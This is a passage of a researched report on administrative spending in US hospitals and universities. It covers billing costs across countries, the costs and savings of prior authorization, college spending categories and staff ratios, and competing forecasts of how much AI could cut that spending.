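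The estimates are probably low because they leave out contract negotiations and everything insurers spend. Including insurers' spending could more than double the total. The estimates also come from interviews and productivity standards, not from timing real bills. Tseng and colleagues blame insurers' differing requirements for much of the cost, but their model couldn't test this because they assumed that every insurer asks for similar documentation. Other countries provide better evidence on whether these differences raise costs.

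### The same bill abroad

Richman, Kaplan and colleagues (2022) applied the same method to hospital stays between 2018 and 2020 at six sites in Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and Singapore, in *Billing And Insurance–Related Administrative Costs*. Gilson (2022) reports in *This Chart Shows the Big Admin Costs Behind Americans’ Medical Bills* that processing a bill cost $6 at the Canadian site and $30 at the Dutch one, compared with $124 to $215 in North Carolina. Only the Australian site came close to the American figure, at 80% of it.

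The Dutch result is the most useful one for Americans because the Netherlands also relies on private insurers. It has many insurers but evidently not many sets of billing rules. Most prices are the same for every insurer, and hospitals negotiate only a small fraction of them. Dutch doctors enter one set of codes that serves as both documentation and bill, so hospitals don't need separate coders to translate one into the other. In the United States, coders do this translation, and Richman and colleagues note that hospitals often manipulate the codes to raise revenue.

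The German and Singaporean sites spent about half an hour per patient explaining coverage and expected charges before treatment. Managers at both said this prevented trouble later. Fixing errors and settling disputes cost less than a tenth as much per bill in Germany as in the United States, and about a fifth as much in Singapore.

Richman and colleagues conclude that extensive coding, more than high wages, makes American billing expensive. This conclusion fits Singapore less well. Processing a bill there cost 83% less than in North Carolina, and lower pay explained 40 of those 83 percentage points, a cheaper mix of staff 26, and faster work only 16. The samples are also small. Most countries had one site, and the German figures cover only privately insured patients at a highly specialized one, so the exact ratios could easily change with different hospitals. But a fourfold to sevenfold gap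 between Dutch and American billing costs is too wide for the choice of site alone to explain.

Hospitals can still spend a lot on administration where billing is cheap, however. Around 2010, administration accounted for 19.8% of hospital spending in the Netherlands and 25.3% in the United States, according to an earlier study by Himmelstein and others. Those shares are much closer together than the costs per bill, which suggests that hospitals spend much of their administrative budget on things other than billing.

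### National totals

CAQH estimates that American medical providers and insurers spent $75.3 billion in its latest survey year on routine exchanges such as eligibility checks, claims and payments. Spending fell 9% from the year before even though the number of exchanges rose 10%. An exchange costs a provider about $8 by hand and $3 electronically. Making the remaining exchanges fully electronic would save $18.7 billion, a quarter of the total. The estimate covers only exchanges between the two sides, so it misses most of the work of documentation and coding.

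The American Hospital Association estimates that hospitals spent $43 billion in 2025 trying to collect what insurers owed them, including nearly $18 billion on overturning denials. It says the average hospital employed about 64 people on billing and related administration in 2024, or 6.5% of its staff.

The association lobbies for hospitals, and it uses these figures to argue that insurers and rising costs are more to blame than hospital prices. It describes the money as payments that insurers "owe," which assumes that the hospital is right, though Medicare Advantage plans never reverse 43% of their denials. It doesn't explain how it reached $43 billion. The $18 billion appears to come from Premier, a company that buys supplies for hospitals and advises them. Premier estimated that providers spend $25.7 billion getting claims through insurers' review and called $18 billion of that potentially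 unnecessary.

Even if the $43 billion figure is accurate, it is a modest share of hospital budgets. The association puts hospitals' labor costs at more than $1 trillion, about 60% of their expenses, so collection takes at most 2.6% of expenses. Many hospitals roughly break even, so collection takes about the same share of revenue, while general administration takes around a fifth.

Some estimates are much larger because they include more kinds of work. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, estimated in 2019 that providers and insurers together spend $496 billion a year on billing and insurance. Fiedler's figure of 11% of health spending would be a little under $600 billion at 2024 levels. Software that speeds up claims and appeals affects only part of this spending.

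### Which of this work would any payment system need?

Whoever pays for care has to know who the patient is and what the doctors did, and someone has to look for fraud. Ontario does very little to look for fraud. Doctors there bill the province on what Richman and colleagues describe as close to an honor system. In 2018 the province's auditor general warned that the government was not policing doctors' billing adequately, and the government set up a new review process the next year. Richman and colleagues therefore doubt that $6 a bill is a sensible target for other countries.

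Other tasks exist because insurers and providers disagree about payment, or because each insurer writes its own rules. Hospitals look up which of several lists a procedure is on, add details to a patient's note to defend a billing code, and resubmit claims that an insurer rejected for a missing form. Insurers employ people to challenge those codes and review the claims. The National Academy of Medicine estimated in 2010 that the United States was spending about twice as much as it needed to on billing and insurance work. Richman and colleagues cite an estimate that simpler, standardized contracts could save $900 to $2,100 on a $22,000 annual premium without changing who insures whom.

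Some of the disputed work saves money, though, because insurers sometimes refuse to pay for care that patients don't need. The best evidence on this is about prior authorization.

### What prior authorization costs and saves

Each prior authorization request costs the insurer $40 to $50 and the provider $20 to $30, according to *Perceptions of prior authorization burden and solutions* (Sahni, Istvan and colleagues, 2024), which takes the figures from earlier work by the same group. The group also surveyed 1,010 employees of providers and 115 of private insurers. Three people on each side typically worked on a case. Billing and coding specialists at providers spent about nine hours a week on these requests, practice managers five, registered nurses two and a half, and doctors one.

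The same group puts the national cost at $35 billion a year. Sending a request electronically instead of by fax, email or mail saves a provider 15 minutes, but CAQH (2026) estimates that switching would save the whole country only $461 million, or about 1% of the $35 billion. Most of the cost probably comes from gathering and judging the evidence.

How often doctors need prior authorization depends on the insurer. Traditional Medicare has rarely required it, but is now testing it on a few services prone to waste. According to Penn LDI, about 25% of Medicare's spending on outpatient services under Part B, which covers doctors' services, would need approval under private plans' rules. *Are the Tradeoffs from Prior Authorization Worth It?* (Altman, 2026) reports that Medicare Advantage plans made 53 million prior authorization decisions in 2024 and denied 7% of the requests. Patients and providers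 appealed about 12% of the denials and won 82% of those appeals. The hospital association's report gives a nearly identical percentage for appeals, but as a share of all requests, which overstates the number of appeals more than tenfold.

Insurers use prior authorization because it reduces spending, by as much as 5% of medical and drug costs according to the Peterson Health Technology Institute. Brot, Burn and colleagues (2024) measured the effect for prescription drugs in Medicare in *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy*. When low-income members don't choose a drug plan, Medicare often assigns them one at random. These patients pay almost nothing for covered drugs, so plans influence which drugs they take mainly through approval rules. Brot and colleagues compared people whose plan restricted a given drug with people in the same region and year whose plan covered it without restrictions.

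Requiring prior authorization for a drug cut its use by 27%. About half of the patients it deterred took a related drug instead, and the others took nothing. Without any prior authorization, Medicare would have spent $96 more per person per year on drugs, an increase of 3.6%, and the health system would have saved about $10 in paperwork. The $96 estimate comes from a model built on random assignments, so it is fairly strong evidence about drugs. The $10 estimate is weaker because Brot and colleagues took the cost of each request from earlier studies, but the true savings would have to be almost ten times as large to exceed the added drug spending.

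Whether patients are better off is much less clear. Brot and colleagues valued the drugs that patients went without at $56 to $207 per person per year, depending on the assumptions, so the loss could be smaller or larger than the saving. Their estimates of the health effects were too imprecise to show harm or benefit.

Insurers had mostly restricted expensive drugs with few users, where a refusal saves a lot and few people have to fill in forms. When Brot and colleagues simulated extending the approval requirement to every drug, the added paperwork cost more than the extension saved. But an insurer whose software could review a request for a few cents would have reason to require approval for many more drugs.

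## How much do universities spend on administration, and what do staff-to-student ratios show?

Universities don't file itemized claims for their teaching, so they avoid most of the billing work that hospitals do. They still spend a great deal on work other than teaching and research, and the administrative share again depends on what counts as administration. At American public four-year colleges, central administration takes about 8% of spending, or about 21% if libraries, deans' offices, admissions and student services are included. At a group of mostly large public universities, about 42% of salary spending goes to non-academic staff, including accountants and groundskeepers.

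### The federal categories

Colleges whose students receive federal aid report their finances every year to the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), part of the US Department of Education, and sort their spending by purpose. The instruction category covers teaching departments, including research without its own budget. Separately funded research has its own category.

Most administrative spending falls under three other headings. Academic support pays for libraries, deans' offices and other help for teaching and research. Student services covers admissions, the registrar's office, activities for students' welfare and social life outside class, and sometimes sports teams and health clinics. Institutional support covers the day-to-day running of the whole college, including its finance, legal and executive offices.

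The table below uses figures for public colleges from NCES (2023) and older ones for private colleges from NCES's *Total expenditures of private nonprofit degree-granting postsecondary institutions* (2019).

| Share of all spending | Public four-year, 2021–22 | Public two-year, 2021–22 | Private non-profit, 2017–18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 24.7% | 35.8% | 30.7% |
| Research and public service | 16.3% | 1.5% | 12.1% |
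| Academic support | 7.8% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Student services | 4.6% | 10.9% | 8.5% |
| Institutional support | 8.1% | 16.6% | 12.8% |
| The three support categories together | 20.6% | 35.6% | 29.9% |
| Hospitals, housing, student grants and other | 38.4% | 27.1% | 27.3% |

Some public four-year colleges own hospitals, which took 17.6% of the group's spending and so lowered the share that went to support. Without the hospitals, the three support categories make up 25% of the remaining spending. NCES's *Postsecondary Institution Expenses* (2023) compares colleges on their core expenses, which leave out hospitals, dormitories, dining halls and independent research centers. It gives combined support figures for private colleges, and multiplying its totals per student by the percentages for public colleges gives the matching public figures.

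| 2020–21 | Support categories as share of core expenses | Support spending per student | Instruction spending per student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public four-year | 28% | about $11,000 | $13,540 |
| Public two-year | 36% | about $7,700 | $8,040 |
| Private non-profit four-year | 40% | $20,400 | $20,060 |
| For-profit four-year | 68% | $11,790 | about $4,600 |

For-profit colleges have the highest administrative share mainly because they spend so little on teaching. Their support spending per student is close to that of public four-year colleges, but they spend only a third as much on instruction. A high administrative share can mean that a college has a large bureaucracy or that it spends little on teaching. NCES warns that public and private colleges follow different accounting standards, so small gaps between them mean little.

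American school districts also report their spending by function, and NCES (2026) covers the 2024 fiscal year. A district's head office resembles a university's finance or personnel office, but most districts don't recruit applicants, award scholarships or manage research grants. Because a university's support categories include some work that districts don't do, the two sets of percentages measure different things.

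### Deans, chairs and computer systems

The federal spending categories don't match what most people would call administration. Kelchen (2026) notes in *Exploring Factors Influencing Administrative Spending in Higher Education* that deans count as academic support, in the same category as libraries. Department chairs count as instruction, although they manage budgets and staff.

Information technology has no fixed place in the federal spending categories, because it mostly developed after the government drew them up. Colleges report it under different headings depending on how they prepare their technology budgets, and human resources is similarly spread around. Academic advisers can appear under instruction, academic support or student services. If a college moves its advisers from one heading to another, its priorities will seem to change suddenly in its federal report, although nobody's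 job has changed.

Some administration falls outside the three support categories. The hospital category, for example, includes hospitals' own administrative and financial offices. The institutional support figure of 8% is therefore too low as an estimate of all administration.

The combined figure of 21% also leaves out some administration, but it includes librarians, counselors and tutors, whose work many people would call education. The Century Foundation, a think tank, handles this by using two measures of what colleges spend on students. One counts only formal instruction, and the other adds educational activities outside the classroom. A tutoring center would look like overhead under the first measure but not the second.

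### Has the administrative share grown?

Federal data show little recent growth in the share of college spending that goes to support. At public colleges of all levels, the three support categories fell from 23.5% of spending in 2009–10 to 22.4% in 2021–22, according to NCES. But hospital spending per student more than doubled over those years after adjusting for inflation, which pushed down every other category's share. Excluding hospital spending, the support share rose slightly, from 26.1% to 26.6%.

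Spending per student rose much faster. After inflation, public colleges spent 30% more per student on the three support categories in 2021–22 than in 2009–10, and 12% more on instruction. Falling enrollment explains part of both increases, since a college with fewer students still needs a registrar and an accounting system. The effect is clearest at two-year colleges, where total spending on institutional support rose 15%, less than inflation, but spending per student rose 54% after inflation.

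At for-profit colleges, by contrast, support spending rose from 53% of total spending in 1999–2000 to 66% in 2009–10, while the sector's spending grew fivefold, according to another table from NCES (2023).

Benjamin Kay and Andrea Honeycutt argue in *How Much Are Colleges Spending on Overhead* that colleges' own reports understate the growth over a longer period. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group that often criticizes college administrators, published the study in June 2025. In the federal data, Kay and Honeycutt find that the administrative share has risen by only 1 to 3 percentage points since the 1980s. In payroll records from 140 public colleges in California, Michigan, Texas and Virginia, they find that administrators' share of pay has risen by 6 to 9 points, or 20% to 25%.

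The study covers nearly four decades, and its chart runs from 1980 to 2022. Kay and Honeycutt obtained job titles and salaries through open-records requests and sorted more than 130,000 titles into academic, administrative and other jobs. Their figure for administrators' pay also includes pay for the "other" jobs.

Kay and Honeycutt's federal measure counts academic support as educational spending, so a new associate dean doesn't raise the administrative share, although one presumably does in their payroll measure. If deans' offices have grown, that would explain some of the gap between the two measures. The federal measure also includes non-pay spending and covers the whole country, while the payroll measure covers public colleges in four states.

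Kelchen considers the payroll method arguably better than the federal one but objects that it puts each person entirely into one category. Suppose a department chair earns $150,000 and spends half her time running the department and half on teaching and research. Federal accounts count all of her pay as instruction, while Kay and Honeycutt count all of it as administration. HelioCampus, a company that compares labor costs across universities, would assign $75,000 to each category.

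This problem affects the level of the administrative share of payroll more than its trend. If chairs make up the same share of payroll every year, counting them as administrators raises the administrative share as much in the 1980s as in the 2020s. The growth figure would be too high only if mixed jobs had become more common or better paid. That is possible, but nobody has shown it.

The true increase since the 1980s is therefore probably more than 1 to 3 points, but the payroll figure is less certain than FIRE's claim that administrative costs are "exploding" implies. The amount of money is also smaller than "exploding" suggests. Kay and Honeycutt estimate that if colleges had kept the spending shares of 1980–85, they would have had $15 billion to $22 billion more for teaching, research and student aid in 2021. That is 2% to 3% of the about $702 billion that American colleges spent in 2020–21.

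### Administration inside academic schools

University administrators also work outside the central offices. Most large universities consist of schools, such as law, medicine and engineering, each with its own dean, advisers, accountants and computer staff. *An Analysis of Academic School Spending in Higher Education* (Kelchen, 2026) examines spending within these schools, using HelioCampus's records of $190 billion in salaries from 2020 to 2024. The records cover more than 100 universities and university systems and assign each person's time to functions such as teaching, finance and student services, wherever the person works.

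Academic schools accounted for 73% of all pay, and central and other non-academic units for 27%. Arts and sciences schools spent 86% of their payroll on academic work, engineering schools 81%, medical schools 67% and veterinary schools 57%. The shares are lower in the health fields partly because HelioCampus counts clinical staff as neither academic nor administrative. Law schools spent 9.3% of their payroll on student services and 5.2% on general administration, the highest shares of any type of school.

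Administrative functions other than athletics account for a little under a fifth of academic schools' payroll, or about 14% of all university pay. The same functions in non-academic units account for about 23% of all university pay. Nearly two-fifths of administrative pay therefore goes to people working in academic schools, most of whom are not counted in the federal category for institutional support. Automating only a university's central offices would not reduce this part of administrative pay.

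Kelchen also found that schools with a larger non-academic share of pay spent less per degree, after he adjusted for differences such as size and the proportion of graduate degrees. He thinks this should make critics of "administrative bloat" somewhat more cautious. It might mean that advisers and support staff help more students finish. A simpler possible explanation is faculty pay. When a school pays its professors more, its cost per degree rises and its non-academic share of pay falls, even if the administrators do nothing differently.

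Kelchen reviews studies of universities in the United Kingdom, Australia and the United States. They have generally found that results improve as administrative spending rises to a certain point, then get worse as it rises further. One American study that measured administrative staffing rather than spending found the opposite pattern.

Administrative staffing can also fall. A school's total payroll went down in about a fifth of cases. In those cases, the number of employees in general administration fell 80% of the time, and the median change was -9.5%, compared with -5% for academic employees. General administration also shrank in more than half of the cases in which payroll stayed level or rose. Schools mostly cut support staff in departments and cut executive positions much less often.

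These universities may be unusually keen on controlling costs, since they pay HelioCampus for this kind of analysis. HelioCampus also gave Kelchen a grant for the research. The universities were fairly prosperous during the period he studied, so he may have seen milder cuts than colleges in financial trouble would make.

### How many employees does a university have per student?

Critics of university administration often cite staff-to-student ratios. In 2023, the former education secretary Betsy DeVos wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that Stanford University had more administrators than undergraduates. According to Kelchen, she misread federal data by counting research employees, most of whom are paid from grants, as administrators. He found the same reasoning in a peer-reviewed article.

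Other ratios are accurate but easy to misunderstand because "non-faculty" covers far more than administrators. The Progressive Policy Institute's *How to Cut Administrative Bloat at U.S. Colleges* (2023) reports that top American universities have one non-faculty employee for every four students and one faculty member for every eleven. The federal staff categories in the Cleveland Fed's *Trends in Employment at US Colleges and Universities* (2016) include healthcare practitioners, service workers, and construction and maintenance workers, as well as office staff.

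A made-up university with 20,000 students shows how much these groups can matter.

| Employees counted | Number | Employees per 100 students |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone on the payroll | 20,000 | 100 |
| Without 10,000 hospital employees | 10,000 | 50 |
| Also without 3,000 graduate assistants | 7,000 | 35 |
| Also without 3,000 faculty and researchers | 4,000 | 20 |

This university has one employee per student, but only one non-academic employee for every five students. Those 4,000 non-academic employees still include cooks, electricians, librarians and campus police.

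Mark Kantrowitz, who writes about student financial aid, made a similar adjustment with real data in *The Truth About Administrative Bloat At U.S. Colleges* (2026). He took the 2024 federal figures for individual colleges and subtracted healthcare staff and graduate student employees. The remaining staff, including faculty, equaled 15% of students at the median college and 21% on average. Non-academic staff alone equaled 7% at the median and 10% on average. The averages are higher because medical schools and graduate-only institutions have many employees and few students. At the median ratios, a college with 10,000 students would have about 1,500 employees, 700 of them in non-academic work.

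Kantrowitz rejects the viral claims, but his own figures for elite universities are still high. At the eight Ivy League colleges, the number of employees equals 60% of the number of students, or 37% without faculty and researchers. The 37% figure is over five times his median for non-academic staff across all colleges, but the two aren't fully comparable because he describes subtracting healthcare and graduate student staff only for the national comparison.

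The staff-to-student ratio also depends on how students are counted. Kantrowitz counts 25.7 million students nationally, which appears to include everyone who enrolled at any time during the year. Dividing his 4 million college employees by that number gives about 16 employees per 100 students. The ratio would be higher if two half-time students counted as one, as they do in federal spending figures. His medians also give a college of 500 students the same weight as a university of 50,000.

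Staff ratios are a poor measure of cost. A university that hires a contractor to run its dining halls lowers its ratio, even if meals cost as much as before. Kelchen looked at pay instead, which also varies widely. Among universities that spent 40% to 45% of their payroll on non-academic work, the middle half spent from $6,332 to $10,426 per student on it. The range is wide mainly because some of these universities have much larger payrolls per student.

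### How much of the budget is administrative pay?

How much software could save by doing office work depends on how much of a university's budget pays people to do that work. EAB, a consultancy that advises colleges, used federal data and university budgets to build a model budget in *Understanding the Revenues and Costs of Research-Intensive Colleges and Universities*. It shows how a typical research university spends $100 million and what part of each category is labor. The last two columns apply EAB's labor percentages to the federal spending shares for public four-year colleges.

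| | Share of EAB's model budget | Labor within the category | Labor as share of budget | Federal spending share | Labor using federal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional support | 8% | 64% | 5.1% | 8.1% | 5.2% |
| Academic support | 9% | 60% | 5.4% | 7.8% | 4.7% |
| Student services | 5% | 54% | 2.7% | 4.6% | 2.5% |
| Total | 22% | | 13.2% | 20.6% | 12.4% |

Administrative and support labor is about 13% of the budget by EAB's figures and 12% by federal figures. Their agreement is only weak confirmation, because EAB used federal data to build its model. EAB also puts total labor at 56% of expenses, or $56 million, but the labor in its categories adds up to only $48 million. If the missing $8 million is spread across the categories in proportion to their size, administrative and support labor rises to about 15%.

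HelioCampus's payroll records offer a more independent check. In Kelchen's data, salaries averaged 48.8% of expenses and non-academic work accounted for 42.3% of salaries, so non-academic salaries were 20.6% of expenses. That is well above EAB's 13%, but it includes building maintenance, athletics, and administrative work inside academic departments. Without maintenance and athletics, the figure is about 16%. Including employee benefits, which HelioCampus doesn't count, would raise it.

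Other types of college probably spend more of their budgets on this labor. Applying EAB's labor percentages to the federal spending shares gives about 18% at private non-profit colleges and 21% at community colleges. These estimates are rough because EAB's percentages describe research universities. EAB's companion model, *Understanding the Revenues and Costs of Private Colleges and Universities* (2025), also puts labor at 56% of all expenses, which suggests that the percentages aren't far off for private colleges.

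At public four-year colleges, 12.4% of spending goes to administration, or about $7,200 per full-time student in 2022–23 dollars. That share is much larger than the 3.6% of expenses that urban hospitals spend on administrative and general salaries, although the hospital figure is narrower. If software did half of the administrative work and colleges cut pay in proportion, they would save about $3,600 per student before the cost of the software.

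That is an upper estimate for a 50% cut in paperwork, because much of this labor isn't paperwork. Student services includes counselors and, at some colleges, coaches, and academic support includes librarians. In Kelchen's payroll data, the functions that are mostly office work (finance, human resources, general administration and research administration) take 11.3% of salaries, or about 5.5% of the whole budget. Halving those salaries would save less than 3% of the budget. Some work in information technology, communications, fundraising and student services is also routine, so the amount software could affect probably lies between the two estimates.

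## Why do some economists and technologists expect large savings from AI?

Most of the work in a hospital billing office or a university finance department is reading documents, applying rules to them and writing more documents. Large language models can now do all of this, and AI agents, which are programs that carry out whole tasks instead of answering single questions, can do it with little supervision. Optimists argue that if agents can do clerks' tasks for much less money, hospitals and universities will need fewer clerks and will soon spend a much smaller share of their budgets on administration.

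Prior authorization is a good example. Jeremy Friese, a former radiologist who runs a company that sells prior authorization software, says hospitals rely on "warehouses of humans" to send requests by fax and web portal, according to AJMC's *Experts Weigh Cost-Saving Promises of AI in Health Care* (2026). His company's software checks whether a treatment needs approval and gathers the supporting records from the patient's file.

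Each prior authorization request now costs the provider and the insurer about $70 together. Suppose software handles each request for $1 on each side, and people still have to take over one request in five at the old cost. The average cost falls to $16. The $1 is an invented figure, but the saving depends mostly on how many requests still need a person, because that work accounts for $14 of the $16. Paragon Health Institute's *Lowering Health Care Costs Through AI*, a think-tank paper, cites a McKinsey estimate that AI could cut the manual effort in prior authorization by 50% to 75%.

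Paragon also stresses that a clinic often has to double its staff to double the work it does, while software can take on more work at little extra cost. According to *The barriers to realizing AI's promise in health care* (Owens, 2026), the Peterson Health Technology Institute similarly concluded in an October 2026 report that with AI, the amount of work done no longer depends on the size of the workforce.

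If administration is a quarter of health spending and AI halves its cost, total spending falls by 12.5% and the administrative share drops to about 14%. But this assumes the amount of paperwork stays the same. In the example above, if insurers responded to $16 requests by demanding approval a little over four times as often, the total cost would return to its original level.

### Cheaper paperwork or free doctors?

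Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist, makes much larger claims. *AI Dystopia or Utopia* (2025), a slide deck from his firm, Khosla Ventures, promises near-free AI doctors for every person and AI tutors for every child, around the clock. Quartz reported that he told a conference he expected the technology to arrive within 10 to 15 years and full adoption to take 20 to 25. His firm was an early investor in OpenAI, so he stands to gain if people believe him.

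Khosla extends the argument to the whole economy. He told Fortune (2026) that from about 2030 AI will be capable of doing 80% of all jobs, and that most of the $15 trillion that goes to labor in the United States will disappear, creating a "hugely deflationary economy." He predicts that by 2040 $10,000 could buy more than a $100,000 income does today, and that health care will be nearly free except for procedures such as heart surgery (Fortune, 2026). He also expects free education and calls the future of the four-year college "a real question" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Silicon Valley investor Vinod Khosla predicts education will be free*). The $15 trillion is also workers' income, and Khosla suggests that governments could cover people's much smaller living costs with a basic income or a similar payment.

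These predictions depend on AI replacing doctors and teachers. Administrative savings couldn't be that large, because administration makes up only about a third of health spending even by Himmelstein and colleagues' broad definition. Replacing teachers would also avoid Baumol's cost disease, in which labor-intensive services become more expensive as wages rise elsewhere in the economy, while automating teachers' paperwork would not. A software tutor can give a lesson without a paid teacher, so the cost can keep falling as computing gets cheaper.

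Paragon also expects more savings from replacing clinicians than from cutting paperwork. It argues that insurers set payment rates in advance for thousands of services, so a doctor's office that saves on staff has no reason to charge less. It says "autonomous care," which software provides without a clinician, would remove a sizable expense from each service and let sellers compete for patients nationwide. One seller, Altchek (2026), has already called on Medicare to pay companies like his less, in *We run AI care companies. Medicare should cut our prices*.

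When Elon Musk predicted that money won't matter in 2036, even Khosla replied that this would be true "only if the politics permits this great abundance" (Fortune, 2026). This is a large condition for health care in particular, because medical licensing and insurance coverage are political decisions.

### The $200 billion to $360 billion estimate

Economists have made smaller and more detailed forecasts. Optimists and skeptics both tend to quote the one by Sahni, Stein and colleagues (2024), who estimated in *The Potential Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Health Care Spending* that AI could cut US health spending by 5% to 10% within five years without reducing quality or access. That is $200 billion to $360 billion a year in 2019 dollars.

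Three of the four researchers, Nikhil Sahni, George Stein and Rodney Zemmel, worked at the consultancy McKinsey, where Zemmel led the digital business. The fourth was David Cutler, a Harvard economist. McKinsey advises health care organizations on projects like these, so it benefits when those organizations expect large savings.

For hospitals, doctors' practices and private insurers, the researchers used McKinsey's own data to subtract earnings from 2019 revenue, which gave them total costs. They split these into administrative and medical costs. Then they listed the areas where each group could use AI, such as billing or patient safety, and multiplied the costs in each area by an expected percentage saving. In hospitals, for example, they matched patient safety to $508 billion of clinical labor and estimated a saving of $15 billion to $25 billion, or about 3% to 5%. They scaled down the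 result for private insurers to estimate savings for government insurers, and the result for doctors' practices to estimate savings for dentists and other providers.

| | Total costs, 2019 | Net saving per year | Part of the saving from administration | Cut in administrative costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | $1,096 billion | $60–120 billion | about 40% | 9–19% |
| Physician groups | $711 billion | $20–60 billion | about 50% | 4–14% |
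| Private insurers | $1,135 billion | $80–110 billion | about 20% | 8–14% |
| Public insurers | $511 billion | $30–40 billion | about 20% | not given |
| Dentists, home care and others | $817 billion | $10–30 billion | about 50% | not given |
| All | | $200–360 billion | about 35% | 7–14% |

Administration accounts for only about a third of the total, or $65 billion to $135 billion, which is roughly 2% to 4% of health spending. The rest comes from changes in care, such as using operating rooms more fully and preventing hospital readmissions. Private insurers save mostly by paying for less care, partly by detecting fraud better.

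If administration starts at a quarter of health care spending, these figures would lower its share only to about 24%, because administrative costs would fall by 7% to 14% and medical costs by 5% to 8%. The estimate therefore offers little support for the idea that the administrative share will shrink fast. Sahni and colleagues considered only health care, but if public four-year colleges made the same 7% to 14% cut in their three support categories, they would save about 1.4% to 2.9% of their budgets.

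The savings percentages come from the consultants' experience with clients, since few experiments existed. Sahni and colleagues describe this evidence as less rigorous than that of traditional economics papers. They also assume that every organization that could use the software does so, though in their experience fewer than 10% had fully built AI into their work at the time.

Their figures subtract the yearly cost of running the software but not the cost of setting it up, which they put at 1 to 1.5 times the annual saving, or $200 billion to $540 billion. The first 12 to 18 months of savings would therefore go toward repaying the setup cost.

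Two of their case studies show how AI can save work without saving money. One hospital group's virtual agent cut calls to its call center by nearly 30%, and managers moved the staff to other tasks. Another hospital used AI to reschedule its operating rooms, which opened up 30% more free time and made it easier to treat urgent patients sooner. Patients benefited in both cases, but neither reported cutting its payroll.

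The $360 billion estimate may also be too low. The researchers presented it in September 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and counted only the technology of the time. They excluded generative AI, which writes text and is the basis of today's agents, and expected it to add to the savings. The estimate is therefore not a forecast for AI agents.

### Would hospitals use AI to cut costs?

David Chan, a physician and health economist at Stanford, questioned the forecast in the same book. Sahni and colleagues had blamed the slow spread of AI in health care mostly on management problems, including old computer systems, scattered data and a shortage of skilled staff. In *Comment on “The Potential Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Health Care Spending”*, Chan (2024) objected that other industries have these problems too, so they can't explain why health care lags.

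His own explanation is that insurers mostly pay hospitals for each service and many hospitals face little competition, so hospitals have not usually raised profits by cutting costs. He expects organizations to use AI for their own benefit, which may not include lower costs, however good the software is. He suggests studying which health systems have adopted AI and what happened to their spending afterwards.

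Investors' figures don't settle this dispute. Pennic (2026), in *Bain & Bessemer 2026 Scorecard Reveals Healthcare AI Delivers 3.5x ROI*, reports that health care AI returns 3.5 times its cost within 12 months, and that agents in the revenue cycle return four times their cost. A hospital can earn that return by employing fewer clerks or by collecting more money from insurers, but only employing fewer clerks makes the system cheaper to run.

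Kocher, Zhao and Duffy go further than Chan in *Thinking About the Impact of AI on U.S. Health Care Costs*. They argue that AI is more likely to raise costs than to slow their growth in the short to medium term, as long as insurers pay for each service and a few large hospital and insurance companies dominate many markets. They call the article a thought exercise, so it has no more experimental evidence behind it than the McKinsey estimate.

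### The newer forecasts

In August 2026, Sahni and Cutler, with three new co-authors, published another paper on the subject, *The Value Opportunity from Artificial Intelligence in U.S. Health Care Spending* (Sahni, O'Gorman and colleagues, 2026). In September, Sahni and others published an article in the medical journal *JAMA* on how to keep health care below 20% of GDP in 2034. *A critical look at what initiatives can control US health care spending* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) reports that AI supplies over 60% of the maximum saving projected in the *JAMA* article. Paying hospitals the same rates as cheaper clinics for outpatient care comes second, at 22%.

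The *JAMA* goal is more modest than it sounds. Staying under 20% would mean spending $242 billion less than currently projected, but health care's share was 18.4% in May 2026, so the country could meet the goal even if that share rose. The 2024 estimate, by contrast, was for a cut from actual 2019 spending.

Levin-Scherz, a physician who writes about employers' health plans, doubts that AI will deliver the savings expected of it. He points out that providers already use AI to justify billing at higher rates, and that detecting disease earlier with software will also lead to more treatment. He adds that small practices that struggle to afford the systems may sell themselves to larger groups, which tends to raise prices.

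Mehmet Oz, who heads the agency that runs Medicare, expects AI to "turbocharge" medical billing and raise costs at first, but he thinks the later savings will justify the increase (Hughes 2026, *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says*). Hannah Neprash, a health economist at the University of Minnesota who spoke on the same panel as Friese, said nobody yet knows how AI will affect total health spending.

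Research on other countries finds a larger role for administration. *Bayesian Analysis of AI-Driven Cost Savings in UK and Australian Health Care* attributes most of the potential savings there to better workforce management, such as scheduling, and suggests that administrative uses may pay off better than clinical ones. But the inputs come from a mix of published studies rather than measured national savings, and the researchers advise treating the results as upper bounds.

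### What happened to earlier forecasts?

Similar savings have been predicted in health care before. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 required the government to set standard formats for electronic claims, and the federal health department forecast net savings of about $30 billion over ten years.

The industry adopted the formats, and electronic exchanges cost less than manual ones. But insurers kept their own rules about the evidence a claim needed, which staff still had to meet. By Himmelstein and Woolhandler's estimates, the administrative share of health spending continued to grow between 1999 and 2017, though it might have grown even more without the standards.

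Electronic health records were the next big hope. In 2005, researchers at RAND, a non-profit research organization, projected that the records could eventually save more than $81 billion a year. Companies that sold such systems, including Cerner and General Electric, helped pay for the study. According to Chan, fewer than 5% of hospitals had adopted the technology by 2008, and most hospitals adopted it only after federal law gave them strong incentives.

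In 2013, other RAND researchers revisited the 2005 projection and found mixed evidence on efficiency and safety. Yearly health spending had grown by about $800 billion, but that alone doesn't refute the projection, because nobody knows what spending would have been without the records. The researchers blamed slow adoption, systems that were hard to use and couldn't exchange data, and hospitals that had not reorganized their work around the software. The 2005 projection had assumed wide adoption and connected systems. Sahni and colleagues assume full adoption, which may also not happen.

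Caroline Pearson, who runs the Peterson Health Technology Institute, writes in *AI Has the Potential to Lower Healthcare Spending. Will it?* (2026) that her institute has assessed more than 60 digital health products and found that efficiency gains don't automatically lower spending. She gives the example of a tool that saves a health system $10 million in labor but costs $12 million.

Recent productivity figures aren't encouraging either. *What to expect in US healthcare in 2027 and beyond*, a McKinsey report (Patel and Singhal, 2026), finds that productivity in health care delivery fell by about 1% a year from 2019 to 2025, while it grew by 2% a year in the private economy. The pandemic disrupted hospitals during part of that period, so the decline isn't a reliable measure of software's effect. But those years include the first three in which hospitals could buy generative AI.

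### Why agents might be different

Optimists reply that earlier software put the forms on a screen but still needed people to fill them in. HJBR's *The Future of Healthcare* (2026), a trade journal article, describes the old arrangement, in which clinicians entered information, retrieved it and decided what to do next. An AI agent can identify what a patient needs and take the next step itself.

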